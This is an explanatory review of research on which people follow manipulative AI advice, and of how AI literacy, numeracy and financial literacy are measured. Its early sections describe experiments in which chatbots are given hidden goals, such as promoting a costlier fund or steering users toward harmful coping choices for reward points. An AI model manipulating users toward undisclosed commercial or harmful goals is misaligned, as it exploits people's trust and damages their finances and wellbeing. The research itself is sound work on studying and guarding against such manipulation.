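# Who follows manipulative AI advice: how AI knowledge, numeracy and financial literacy are measured and what they predict

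## What does it mean to follow manipulative AI advice, and why ask who does?

A saver choosing between two funds that track the same share index asks a chatbot which one to take. The saver does not know that the company behind the chatbot has instructed it to promote the more expensive fund. Only some savers in this position will end up in that fund.

Research on who follows manipulative AI advice tries to explain that difference. In its experiments, mostly from 2025 and 2026, people talk with an AI adviser that has a hidden goal, and researchers record what they choose. Researchers are most interested in how well someone understands AI tools, handles numbers, or knows the basics of finance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) ran the two-fund case with real money. One fund left the saver with less money than the other whatever the market did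 (economists call such a fund a dominated option).

People already take a good deal of advice from these systems, though estimates of how much depend on the wording of the question. Opinium's *AI and Investing*, a June 2026 survey of 836 UK retail investors (people who invest their own money), found that 54% had used AI for information related to investing. The figure was 78% among those aged 18 to 34 and 22% among those over 55. The fund manager Fidelity International asked a stricter question and found that 23% of UK retail investors use AI to help inform their investment decisions, according to Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026).

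Consulting a chatbot is one thing and doing what it recommends is another, but the second also seems common. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people for a 20-minute conversation with the model GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, although the researchers had told them to treat it with caution. (In a comparison group that only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following advice, so the bar for "following" was apparently low.)

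AI advisers that promote products also influence what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored product when the chatbot had instructions to promote such products, against 22.4% when the products had ordinary search placement. Almost four in ten of those who talked to a persuasive chatbot still picked something else. If a measurable trait distinguished them from the people it persuaded, regulators would know whom to protect, and teachers might know what to teach.

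### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes definitions that fit these experiments well. Persuasion is the broadest term, covering any influence on a belief or action that the target could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes threats. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is persuasion that exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief.

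Manipulation doesn't require false beliefs. A chatbot could play on a saver's fear of missing out, or dwell on the one fee that is lower at the more expensive fund, and every sentence might be true. The hidden aim makes this manipulation, because a saver cannot weigh a goal that nobody has disclosed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a later paper from the same group (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), includes transparent goals in its definition of rational persuasion. The boundary between rational persuasion and manipulation is still hard to draw in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites solid evidence on the benefits of exercise but also shames the client about their body.

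Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt to get round someone's reasoning, and on their account every act of manipulation involves it, even a failed one. Outcome harm arises only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. Either can occur without the other. A saver who sees through the sales talk has suffered process harm but no outcome harm. Honest persuasion can also end badly. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine someone persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

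The distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Experimenters cannot ethically inflict such harm, so they use small sums or hypothetical choices as stand-ins.

Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by counting manipulative cues in the chatbot's messages, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They measure outcome harm by tracking changes in belief and behaviour, and call this measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because a participant may have responded to a sound argument in the same chat. The same caveat applies throughout the field, where following manipulative advice generally means moving towards the option that a manipulative adviser was promoting. Researchers usually don't know which sentence moved the person or whether it was a trick.

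### Trust, reliance and susceptibility

Trust is an attitude towards an adviser, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on reliance, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A person who ignores every chatbot is safe from manipulation but under-relies, because they also reject correct advice.

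Susceptibility is narrower than either. It is how far advice moves a person's choice towards what the adviser promotes, compared with the choice they would have made without it. A saver who would have bought the more expensive fund anyway agrees with the chatbot but was not influenced by it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the advice, so researchers compare groups. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with a close friend, to talk through with an AI agent. Participants switched to a harmful way of coping in 42.3% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent, compared with 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. The manipulation accounts for the difference of roughly 30 percentage points.

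The same subtraction separates poor decision-making from being easy to mislead. Suppose that 80% of financially literate savers and 50% of other savers pick the cheaper fund when left alone, and that a manipulative chatbot lowers these shares to 60% and 30%. Fewer of the less literate savers pick the cheaper fund, but both groups fell by 20 percentage points, so they are equally susceptible on this measure.

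It may seem odd that anyone would follow an adviser they distrust. Several studies have caught people doing it, for different reasons.

One reason people follow advice they distrust is that they have nothing better to go on. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, asked 15 people who were not security professionals to set up a work laptop with a chatbot's help, and secretly switched to a model trained to give bad security advice for the last two of five tasks. Twelve of the 15 acted on at least some of the bad advice. Four gave the chatbot very low trust ratings and followed it anyway. One participant explained that they had no experience with firewalls, so they did what the chatbot told them, with little confidence that it was correct. With only 15 participants, the study shows that this happens but not how common it is.

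People also turn to AI because it is convenient. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their human instructors more than AI but turned to AI more often, because it was always available and nobody would judge them for asking.

Social pressure can lead people to follow another person's advice even when they distrust it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), members of the public chose between two lotteries, one with clearly better prizes, after advice from a stranger who would gain only if they took the worse one. When the adviser didn't disclose this interest, 42% took the worse lottery. When the adviser had to disclose it, trust in the advice fell but the share rose to 76%, apparently because refusing now felt like turning down a request for a favour. The pressure eased when people could decide in private, which suggests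 that it matters less with a chatbot.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found a striking gap between how people judge an AI adviser and whether they follow it. Undergraduates discussed four reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They then discussed a fifth, on which they had felt least sure of their answer. When students got no feedback on who had been right, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them on the fifth question 89% of the time, and the always-right one 90%. In a survey afterwards, students reported more errors from the always-wrong assistant than from the always-right one, so they had some awareness of the difference, at least in hindsight, but it had no visible effect on their choices.

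People may also say they trust a system and then decline to use its advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI stands for explainable AI, concludes that trust questionnaires and measurements of behaviour cannot substitute for each other. Researchers therefore have to observe people's choices to learn who follows manipulative advice.

### How the standard experiment runs

Designs vary, but most are versions of one sequence. The study by Sabour and colleagues, with 233 participants, comes close to the full form:

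1. Participants answer questions about themselves. In this study these covered personality, self-esteem, social support and attitudes to AI, among other things.
2. Participants make a first choice before hearing any advice. Here they rated four options, one good and three harmful, on a ten-point scale.
3. Researchers assign each participant at random to a neutral adviser, a manipulative adviser or, in some studies, no adviser. (Sabour and colleagues did this before the first ratings, which makes little difference as long as participants do not know their group.)
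4. Participant and adviser talk, here for at least ten turns. The manipulative agent's instructions promised it 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one.
5. Participants make their final choice.
6. Researchers debrief them, which means revealing the deception and explaining which option was best.

Because people are randomly assigned to advisers, the groups should differ on average only in their adviser, so a gap in final choices comes from the adviser. The first choice shows who already preferred a bad option before getting advice. Asking people whether the adviser misled them would be a poor substitute, because 86.8% of those who talked to the basic manipulative agent in the purchasing scenarios called it helpful.

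Studies depart from this sequence in ways that change what an "effect of manipulation" means. Sabour and colleagues had no group without an adviser, so their baseline is a helpful chatbot. The comparison group in Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that were themselves slanted towards one option. Greubel and colleagues included a group that received no advice, but they did not record a first choice of fund.

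Akbulut and colleagues asked about AI literacy after the conversation, and Greubel and colleagues asked their financial literacy questions at the end. This timing is probably a minor flaw for a test with right and wrong answers, but it is more worrying for self-ratings, because a smooth chat with an AI could raise people's opinion of their own skill with AI.

### Would knowledge protect people or expose them?

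There are two reasonable guesses about what knowledge does here, and they point in opposite directions.

On one view, knowledge protects people by giving them something to check advice against. The laptop study fits this view. Most participants who were told to disable the screen lock recognised the advice as bad, and one ignored the suggestion of a three-letter password because they remembered the usual rules. Participants were more trusting of bad advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which Lit and colleagues attribute to a false justification that matched what participants already believed. One participant who did distrust it noticed that it conflicted with advice they had received before. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. In their experiment without feedback, the first conversation was about a question on which the student had felt confident.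 When the assistant disagreed with the student in that conversation, it succeeded 88% of the time if it argued for the truth and 54% if it argued for a falsehood. On the final question, where students had felt least sure, arguing for the truth gave no advantage. Students who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, resisted persuasion best. Knowledge of AI could also protect people, because someone who knows that chatbots invent facts, and that operators can give chatbots hidden instructions, has a reason to check what they are told.

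Students can be confident and wrong, though. In the same experiment, each extra 10 points of initial confidence cut the odds of persuasion by about a quarter, but that estimate pools students who were right with students who were wrong. Some of the apparent resistance to manipulation may therefore come from students who were wrong and resisted correction.

On the other view, knowledge exposes people, because those who are familiar with AI use it more and believe it more. Opinium found that 45% of investors trust AI chatbots for investment guidance, while 72% of those who had already used AI to learn about investing trust it as a source. The survey does not show whether experience builds trust or trusting people are more likely to try AI. Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not seem to rule out relying on it, either. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, a July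 2026 survey by the UK's financial regulator, covered 666 people aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments. Among them, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, but 56% trusted AI tools and 38% thought it fine to base an investment decision on AI output alone. The experimental evidence is thinner. Sabour and colleagues found that people with more trust in AI made somewhat more harmful financial choices, but the link was weak and not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.09).

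Both views could be right about different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how fund fees work helps a saver judge a recommendation, while knowing how to use a chatbot may mainly make the saver more likely to ask for one. The views could also apply to different decisions, since a person first decides whether to consult an AI and then whether to believe it. The experiments mostly test the second decision because they require participants to talk to the model. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, and Greubel and colleagues at least one message. If AI-literate people encounter more manipulation simply because they consult chatbots more often, they could appear no more susceptible than anyone else in a laboratory study, which would not measure the extra bad advice they follow at home.

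## How do researchers measure what people know about AI and how confident they are with it?

Researchers can only find out whether knowledge of AI protects people or exposes them if they can measure that knowledge. Studies use overlapping names for four different things, and someone can score high on one and low on another:

- Experience is how much a person uses AI. A typical question asks how often they use tools such as ChatGPT, from never to always.
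- Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a task. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, asked people how confident they were that they could complete academic writing in English on their own.
- Self-rated AI literacy is how much people think they know about AI. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, asked teachers how far they agreed that they could tell AI devices from other devices.
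- Tested AI literacy is how well people answer questions about AI that have right and wrong answers. A question from Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024), in *GLAT*, asks which of four statements best describes a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The right answer is that it produces text by predicting the next word from the words before it.

Someone can use a chatbot every day without learning how it works. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied how 500 US adults judged AI as a source of health information. They separately measured participants' familiarity with AI, how often they used it and, using a test, their knowledge of it. Warnings about AI's risks lowered trust most among people with low test scores, but the researchers detected no such difference by familiarity or frequency of use.

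### Self-efficacy, from computers to chatbots

The psychologist Albert Bandura defined self-efficacy as people's belief that they can organise and carry out the actions a task requires. This belief can be wrong. Park and colleagues note that research has linked it to which tasks people take on, how much effort they make and how long they persist.

Compeau and Higgins applied the idea to computers in 1995. Their questionnaire asks people to imagine they have a new software package for their work. It then asks whether they could complete a job with it under various conditions, such as with nobody around to tell them what to do or with only the manual. People who answer yes also rate how confident they are. Varying the conditions is informative because many people could do the job with a colleague beside them but not alone.

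Newer scales measure people's confidence in using AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of 24 studies of AI-related measures, describes one called T-GASE, which has 23 items about AI that generates text. Verí treats this confidence, or self-efficacy, as related to AI literacy but not a form of it, because believing one can do a task is not direct evidence of doing it correctly.

Questions about confidence with AI work best when they name a specific task. Otherwise, one person may think of drafting emails and another of checking a medical claim, and their answers will not be comparable. The problem is worse in experiments on advice, where a general question would mix up at least two kinds of confidence that matter. A saver may feel able to choose a fund without help, which should make them rely less on a chatbot. They may also feel skilled at using chatbots to choose funds, which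 could make them rely on one more.

Zhou and colleagues asked more narrowly how confident people felt deciding when and whether to use a language model for health information. People who had seen only a standard disclaimer averaged 3.97 out of 5. The study did not test whether they decided well.

### Scales on which people rate their own AI literacy

Three self-report scales are common in this field. The AI literacy scale that Wang, Rau and Yuan published in 2023 has 12 statements about the respondent's awareness, use and evaluation of AI, and about the ethics of using it.

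The Meta AI Literacy Scale (MAILS), also from 2023, is broader. Its core areas are using AI, understanding it, detecting it, evaluating and creating it, and AI ethics. It also has sections on self-efficacy and on managing one's own reactions to AI, and researchers can use the sections separately. In a ten-item short form, people rate how well developed each of their abilities is, from 0 (hardly at all) to 10 (almost perfectly).

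Part of MAILS concerns "persuasion literacy", which includes a person's sense that they notice when AI is influencing their decisions. If such items predict who resists a manipulative chatbot, people may have guessed fairly accurately how easily they are influenced, so the result would not show that knowledge of AI protects anyone.

The six-item Perceived AI Literacy Questionnaire (PAILQ-6) is short enough to add to almost any survey. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave it to 285 US adults and measured their use of AI and trust in AI separately. The average score was 5.16 on a scale from 1 to 7, above the midpoint. Because people rate their own AI literacy, the score does not show whether they are right.

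Scores from different short versions of a scale are not interchangeable, because the versions can measure noticeably different things even when they have the same number of items. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also used ten items from MAILS, but it scored answers from 1 to 7 and included items on self-efficacy, persuasion and data literacy that the standard short form leaves out.

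In the same study, some participants took an interactive tutorial in which they played a language model in training, and others watched a video on the history of AI. Afterwards the tutorial group rated their AI literacy higher, at an average of 55.2 out of 70 against 51.4. A second difficulty is that these ratings alone cannot show how much of the gap came from learning and how much from feeling better informed.

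Researchers usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that generally falls between 0 and 1. Alpha is high when people who score well on one item also tend to score well on the others, and many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum acceptable value. Alpha measures consistency, not accuracy, so it could be high even if some people overrate themselves on every item.

### Tests with right and wrong answers

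Until recently, researchers had few alternatives to self-rating. A mid-2024 review, which Verí uses as a starting point, found 13 self-report scales and only three tests. Several new tests have appeared since.

The Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT) covers systems that produce text, images and other content. Jin and colleagues listed 25 concepts from research papers, company material and other sources, and wrote a multiple-choice question for each. They tried the questions on 200 students, dropped five that worked badly and gave the remaining 20 to another 355 students.

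AICOS, the AI Competency Objective Scale, covers AI in general and includes a section on generative AI. To build it, Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, collected 282 questions from existing tests and online courses and narrowed them to 107. They gave these to 514 adults in Germany, who typically took about an hour to finish the survey, and then kept 51 of the questions. A later version has 12 questions. According to Verí, the median score among 2,131 German-speaking adults was 8 out of 12.

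| Measure | Type | Items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short MAILS, as used by Markus and colleagues | Self-rating | 10 | 0.77 |
| Teachers' self-ratings, Zhang and colleagues | Self-rating | 13 | 0.89 |
| Teachers' test, Zhang and colleagues | Test | 18 | 0.85 |
| GLAT, Jin and colleagues | Test | 20 | 0.80 |
| AICOS, Markus and colleagues | Test | 51 | 0.83 |
| Short AICOS, as reported by Verí | Test | 12 | 0.71 |

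Test designers choose questions mainly by their difficulty and discrimination. In the simplest approach, difficulty is the share of people who answer correctly, so a low number means a hard question. The easiest GLAT question, on what generative AI can do accurately, had a difficulty of 0.90. The hardest question that Jin and colleagues kept, on what a large language model is, had a difficulty of 0.27, close to the 0.25 expected from random guessing among four options.

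Discrimination measures how well a question separates people who do well on the whole test from people who do badly. It can run from −1 to 1, and zero means that strong and weak scorers do equally well. A question that everyone gets right has a discrimination of zero, even if it tests an important fact. In GLAT, a question about how an AI hiring tool might be unfair had the highest value, at 0.56. A question about sorting text into categories scored 0.06, and the researchers dropped it and every other question below 0.30.

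Markus and colleagues used a more elaborate method called item response theory, which puts people and questions on the same scale of ability. The chance of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b the question's difficulty, a its discrimination and c the chance that someone with very little knowledge still gets it right. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is halfway between c and certainty. One AICOS question has a difficulty of 1.00 and a guessing value of 0.26, so a person with an ability of 1.00 has a 63% chance of answering it correctly. Here a high difficulty value does mean a hard question.

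The same method shows at which ability levels a test is most precise. GLAT is most precise for people somewhat below average ability, which makes it suitable for finding students who need help. It is less good at distinguishing well-informed people from experts, so a study that used it could miss any protection that only experts have.

The content of these tests matters as much as their statistics. Zhang and colleagues point out that some GLAT questions depend on technical terms such as "token", and may test vocabulary instead of practical competence. Questions can also become outdated. One GLAT question is about whether a language model whose training data stops at some date can summarise the latest financial market trends, but many chatbots can now search the web. A more basic gap for research on manipulation is that none of the original 25 questions covers whether a company can secretly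 instruct a chatbot to promote its products, which may be the most useful thing for a saver to know.

### What a two-question test loses

Experiments are often too short for a full test. Zhou and colleagues used two GLAT questions and gave each participant a score of 0, 1 or 2. They first removed the ethics questions, to avoid making people think about AI's risks before the experiment. They then chose the hardest remaining question (what a large language model is) and the one that best separated high scorers from low scorers (how to treat information from such a model). The average score was 1.08.

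This was a reasonable compromise, but it has drawbacks. Two people who both score 1 may have got different questions right. Guessing also affects scores much more in a short test. Someone who picks at random on both questions has a 44% chance of getting at least one right and a 6% chance of getting both right.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test is made longer or shorter. If a 20-question test has an alpha of 0.80, two typical questions from it should have a reliability of about 0.29. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.40 with some other trait would appear as about 0.21. A study with a two-question test can easily miss a real relationship, so a finding of "no effect of AI literacy" would be weak evidence. The formula can underestimate reliability when designers pick their best questions. It would predict about 0.53 for a 12-question AICOS, but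 the actual short version reached 0.71.

The question about how to treat a model's information may measure attitudes toward AI as well as knowledge. Its correct answer is that a language model is not necessarily more trustworthy than internet sources and that people should check its output. A person could choose that answer because they understand how these models fail or because they dislike AI. Zhou and colleagues also measured trust in AI, so some of the link they found between low scores and high trust may arise because this question and the trust measure capture the same attitude.

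### Do people who rate themselves highly also score highly?

People's ratings of their own AI knowledge barely agree with their test scores, so they are a poor substitute for testing. Verí found three studies that compared total scores on MAILS, a self-rating questionnaire, with scores on a test. The correlations were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Even in the first study, self-ratings accounted for only about 4% of the variation in test scores. The combined estimate was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.16.

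All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-report scale, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The largest study has 77% of the weight in the combined estimate, and Verí notes that its reported significance level does not match its reported sample size. Without that study, the estimate would be about 0.11, which is still very low.

Measurement noise doesn't explain the gap between self-ratings and test scores. A standard correction using the reliabilities in the table raises the correlation for the full AICOS only from 0.04 to 0.05. The tests don't look arbitrary either, because AICOS scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another objective measure of AI knowledge. Markus and colleagues had expected self-ratings and test scores to diverge, and decided in advance that a correlation no higher than 0.20 would count in their test's favour.

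A better objection is that MAILS asks people about their abilities, while the tests ask mostly about facts. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by building a self-rating scale and a test from the same framework and giving both to 288 serving and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Correlations between the parts of the two measures were still low, ranging from 0.07 to 0.24. The highest was between teachers' ratings of their grasp of AI concepts and their scores on conceptual questions.

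Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. The researchers sorted the teachers into six groups by their pattern of scores. One group, of 43 teachers, had rated themselves highly but did relatively badly on the test. Another, of 59, had rated themselves low but scored near the average. Researchers therefore can't correct self-ratings by lowering them all by the same amount.

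Test scores also predicted people's performance with a chatbot better than self-ratings did. Jin and colleagues asked 83 students with healthcare backgrounds to interpret charts with a chatbot's help. Students with higher GLAT scores performed better, even after the researchers adjusted for chart-reading skill and performance without the chatbot. Self-rated skill with ChatGPT did not predict better performance, and its estimated relationship with performance was slightly negative. The chatbot was designed to help, so the result does not show whether GLAT scores predict resistance to a manipulative one.

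Self-reports can still be useful. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking while using AI, covering verification, the motivation to understand, and reflection. In a fact-checking task that used a GPT model, people with higher scores judged more accurately whether claims were true. People may report their habits more accurately than they rate their own knowledge.

### Asking again at every turn

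Most of these measures give each person a single score, but confidence and trust can change during a conversation. Park and colleagues followed 302 people who had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with help from the model GPT-4.1. Before starting, participants rated, from 1 to 7, their confidence in doing academic writing on their own and their trust in language models to support them. At every turn, before they could send the model another message, they rated both again, this time about the essay they were writing.

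Over the conversation, confidence tended to fall and trust tended to rise. People whose confidence declined were more likely to ask the model to edit their text directly, while those whose confidence dropped and then recovered were more likely to ask for feedback.

Using a single question for each belief has clear advantages here, because a ten-item scale before every message would disrupt the conversation. Tracking changes also helps account for differences in how people use rating scales. One person's 5 may be another's 6, but if the same person's rating falls from 5 to 3, their belief has probably changed.

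Any one change in the ratings is harder to interpret. Each rating is a single item, so Cronbach's alpha, which needs several, cannot measure its reliability, and there are no other items to offset a careless answer. The wording also changed slightly, from academic writing in general to the essay at hand, so a shift between the starting score and the next rating may partly reflect the different question. The ratings also cannot establish cause. People may have asked for more edits because they lost confidence, or lost confidence because they watched the model rewrite their work.

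Repeated questions can also change the behaviour researchers want to observe. Afterwards, 76.7% of participants said the ratings had not affected how they used the model, but 19.2% said the ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. The risk would probably be greater in an experiment on manipulation, where a question about trust after every message could make people suspicious of an adviser they would otherwise have believed.

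## How are numeracy and financial literacy measured?

A saver who can check a biased chatbot's arithmetic can catch the bias without knowing anything about AI. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, one fund charged 2 currency units per payment and 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per payment and 3% of the final value. Before any growth, a payment of 50 units is worth (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 in the first fund and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 in the second, so the first is better. For payments of 80 units, the second is better, at 71.8 compared with 71.0.

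Working this out takes some financial literacy to know what the two fees are and some numeracy to combine them. Researchers test the two separately, but the tests overlap more than you would expect from their names.

### Numeracy tests

The numeracy tests in this field come largely from medicine, where researchers wanted to know whether patients understood risks. In 1997, Schwartz and colleagues published a three-question test in a study of how people understand the benefit of breast cancer screening. One question, which UBC Sauder's *Numeracy* lists as a sample, is how many times a fair coin would come up heads in 1,000 flips. In 2001, Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer extended the test to 11 questions, mostly by adding ones about health. A typical added question is how many people out of 100, and then out of 1,000, would get a disease if the chance of getting it is 10%. People's performance did not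 clearly differ between questions about medicine, money and gambling, so studies of financial advice can use these tests too.

Educated people find them easy. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring Risk Literacy*, gave both tests to 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students. The average on the longer test was 9.7 out of 11, and nobody scored below 5. The researchers therefore built the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four harder questions. Two of them require people to work backwards, from a result to where it probably came from. Here is an original question of that kind:

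*A bank makes 20% of its loans online and 80% in branches. Borrowers fall behind on 30% of the online loans and 5% of the branch loans. If a borrower has fallen behind, what is the probability that the loan was made online?*

The easiest way to solve it is to imagine 1,000 loans. The bank made 200 of them online, and 30% of those, or 60, are in arrears. It made the other 800 in branches, and 5% of those, or 40, are in arrears. Of the 100 loans in arrears, 60 were made online, so the answer is 60%. A tempting wrong answer is 30%, which is the chance that an online loan is in arrears, not the chance that a loan in arrears was made online.

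The Berlin test also has a computerized adaptive form. Everyone starts with the same question, which about half of educated people get right. A right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, each chosen so that about half of the people who reach it will get it right. After two or three questions, the test places the person in one of four groups, from least to most numerate, based on their pattern of answers. It takes under three minutes because it skips questions far above or below the person's level.

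Such a short test is bound to be somewhat noisy. The four-question paper version had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.59, below the usual minimum of 0.70. Scores did correlate at 0.91 between two sittings five days apart, but only 13 people took the test twice.

The test can also be too hard. Among 1,612 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, 49% scored in the bottom group and only 13% in the top one. When Cokely and colleagues gave another 206 workers the Berlin questions plus the three easy ones from 1997, the combined scores spread evenly around the middle. The combined test is probably the better choice for a study of ordinary savers.

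### The Big Three and longer tests of financial literacy

For financial literacy, the usual choice is three questions by the economists Annamaria Lusardi and Olivia Mitchell, which researchers call the Big Three:

- Compound interest: if $100 earns 2% a year for five years, will the account hold more than $102, exactly $102 or less?
- Inflation: if savings earn 1% a year while prices rise by 2%, will the money buy more, the same or less after a year?
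- Diversification: is it true that shares in a single company are usually safer than a fund that holds shares in many?

The answers are more, less and no. With compounding, $100 becomes 100 × 1.02⁵ = $110.41, because each year's interest earns interest in later years. Without compounding, it would become $110. The first question is therefore a weak test of whether someone understands compounding, since anyone who notices that the account earns interest for more than one year will get it right.

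Compounding matters much more over a working life. Suppose a saver puts £10,000 into a fund that grows by 5% a year after fees. After 30 years it is worth £43,219. If the fund charged one percentage point more, the money would grow by 4% a year and be worth £32,434, about a quarter less. None of the Big Three questions is about fees, although fees are central to many experiments on biased financial advice.

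Longer tests cover more topics. The version often called the Big Five adds questions on mortgages and on how bond prices respond to interest rates. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, gave 400 South Korean employees five questions on compound interest, inflation, the time value of money (a sum today is worth more than the same sum later) and money illusion (the mistake of feeling richer after a pay rise when prices have gone up just as much). In *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), 184 US adults took a six-question test of investment knowledge, which is closer to what a saver needs when choosing a fund.

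Extra questions also make a score more reliable, but they only help to tell people apart if some people get them wrong.

### When nearly everyone gets full marks

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, gave the Big Three to 285 US adults who then judged pieces of financial advice. The average score was 2.66 out of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.68, which implies that roughly three-quarters of participants answered all three questions correctly.

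This is a ceiling effect. A fund manager and someone who has learned the basics from a newspaper get the same score, so a study that uses this test cannot detect any difference between them. In effect, the study compares about 70 people who missed at least one question with about 215 who missed none. If financial literacy mainly protects experts, or if some of the 70 misread a question, the study could easily find no effect of literacy even if there is one.

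The sample helps explain the high scores. Participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in online studies, and needed at least 100 earlier submissions with an approval rate of 95% or more. They were experienced survey-takers, and some had probably seen the Big Three questions before.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, the other 2026 paper by Kapadia and colleagues, also reports 285 adults with an average age of 39.76, and its literacy scores are identical. The two papers almost certainly used the same participants, so they count as one sample here.

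Numeracy researchers have done the most to fix the problem. In *The numeric understanding measures*, Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2023) tested 84 new questions and built an adaptive test from 13 of them. The test gives each person four questions and places them at one of nine levels. The researchers also made a fixed four-question test, on which 600 Mechanical Turk workers answered slightly under half the questions correctly on average.

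| Test | Who took it | Average score | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Three, Kapadia and colleagues | 285 US adults on Prolific | 2.66 of 3 | 89% |
| Lipkus numeracy test, Cokely and colleagues | 300 people in Berlin | 9.7 of 11 | 88% |
| Schwartz numeracy test, Cokely and colleagues | 300 people in Berlin | 2.4 of 3 | 80% |
| Investment test, *GPT has become financially literate* | 184 US adults on Prolific | 4.69 of 6 | 78% |
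| Four-question test, Silverstein and colleagues | 600 Mechanical Turk workers | 1.84 of 4 | 46% |
| Berlin test on paper, Cokely and colleagues | 300 people in Berlin | 1.6 of 4 | 40% |

The Big Three leave almost no room to distinguish between high scorers, at least in this kind of sample. A test with an average score near the middle usually leaves room to distinguish between people at both ends.

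### Why one test cannot say which skill matters

Researchers often use a third test alongside these two, the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. It has three maths questions that each suggest a quick wrong answer. A similar question might say that a mug and a spoon cost £6 together and the mug costs £5 more than the spoon, then ask how much the spoon costs. Most people first think of £1, but then the mug alone would cost £6. The correct answer is 50p. Researchers use the test to measure whether people stop to check their first answer, a habit that sounds like it would help against a persuasive chatbot.

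People still need arithmetic to answer the cognitive reflection test, and their scores track numeracy closely. In the Berlin sample, cognitive reflection correlated at 0.40 with the Schwartz test, 0.41 with the Lipkus test and 0.56 with the paper version of the Berlin test. The Berlin test's correlation with the Lipkus test was slightly lower, at 0.50, although both are supposed to measure numeracy. The ceiling on the Lipkus test probably lowered that correlation. The Berlin test also correlated at 0.53 with a test of abstract reasoning that uses patterns instead of numbers.

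Financial literacy also overlaps with numeracy. Two of the Big Three questions partly test arithmetic, and Silverstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which training students in numeracy helped preserve their financial literacy over a semester.

This overlap makes it easy to credit the wrong skill. Suppose only numeracy helps people resist a biased adviser, and it correlates with resistance at 0.30 and with financial literacy at 0.50. Financial literacy will then correlate with resistance at 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, although it contributes nothing. With 285 participants, that correlation would normally be statistically significant. Researchers who had measured only financial literacy would report that it protects people, and might recommend teaching them about inflation when teaching percentages would help more.

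Cokely and colleagues found an example of this. On their own, the Schwartz and Lipkus tests each predicted how well people understood everyday risks, such as the claims in a toothpaste advert, with a standardised coefficient of 0.20. When the researchers controlled for cognitive reflection, those coefficients fell to 0.09 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. The coefficient for the paper version of the Berlin test fell from 0.34 to 0.23, but the test still predicted understanding.

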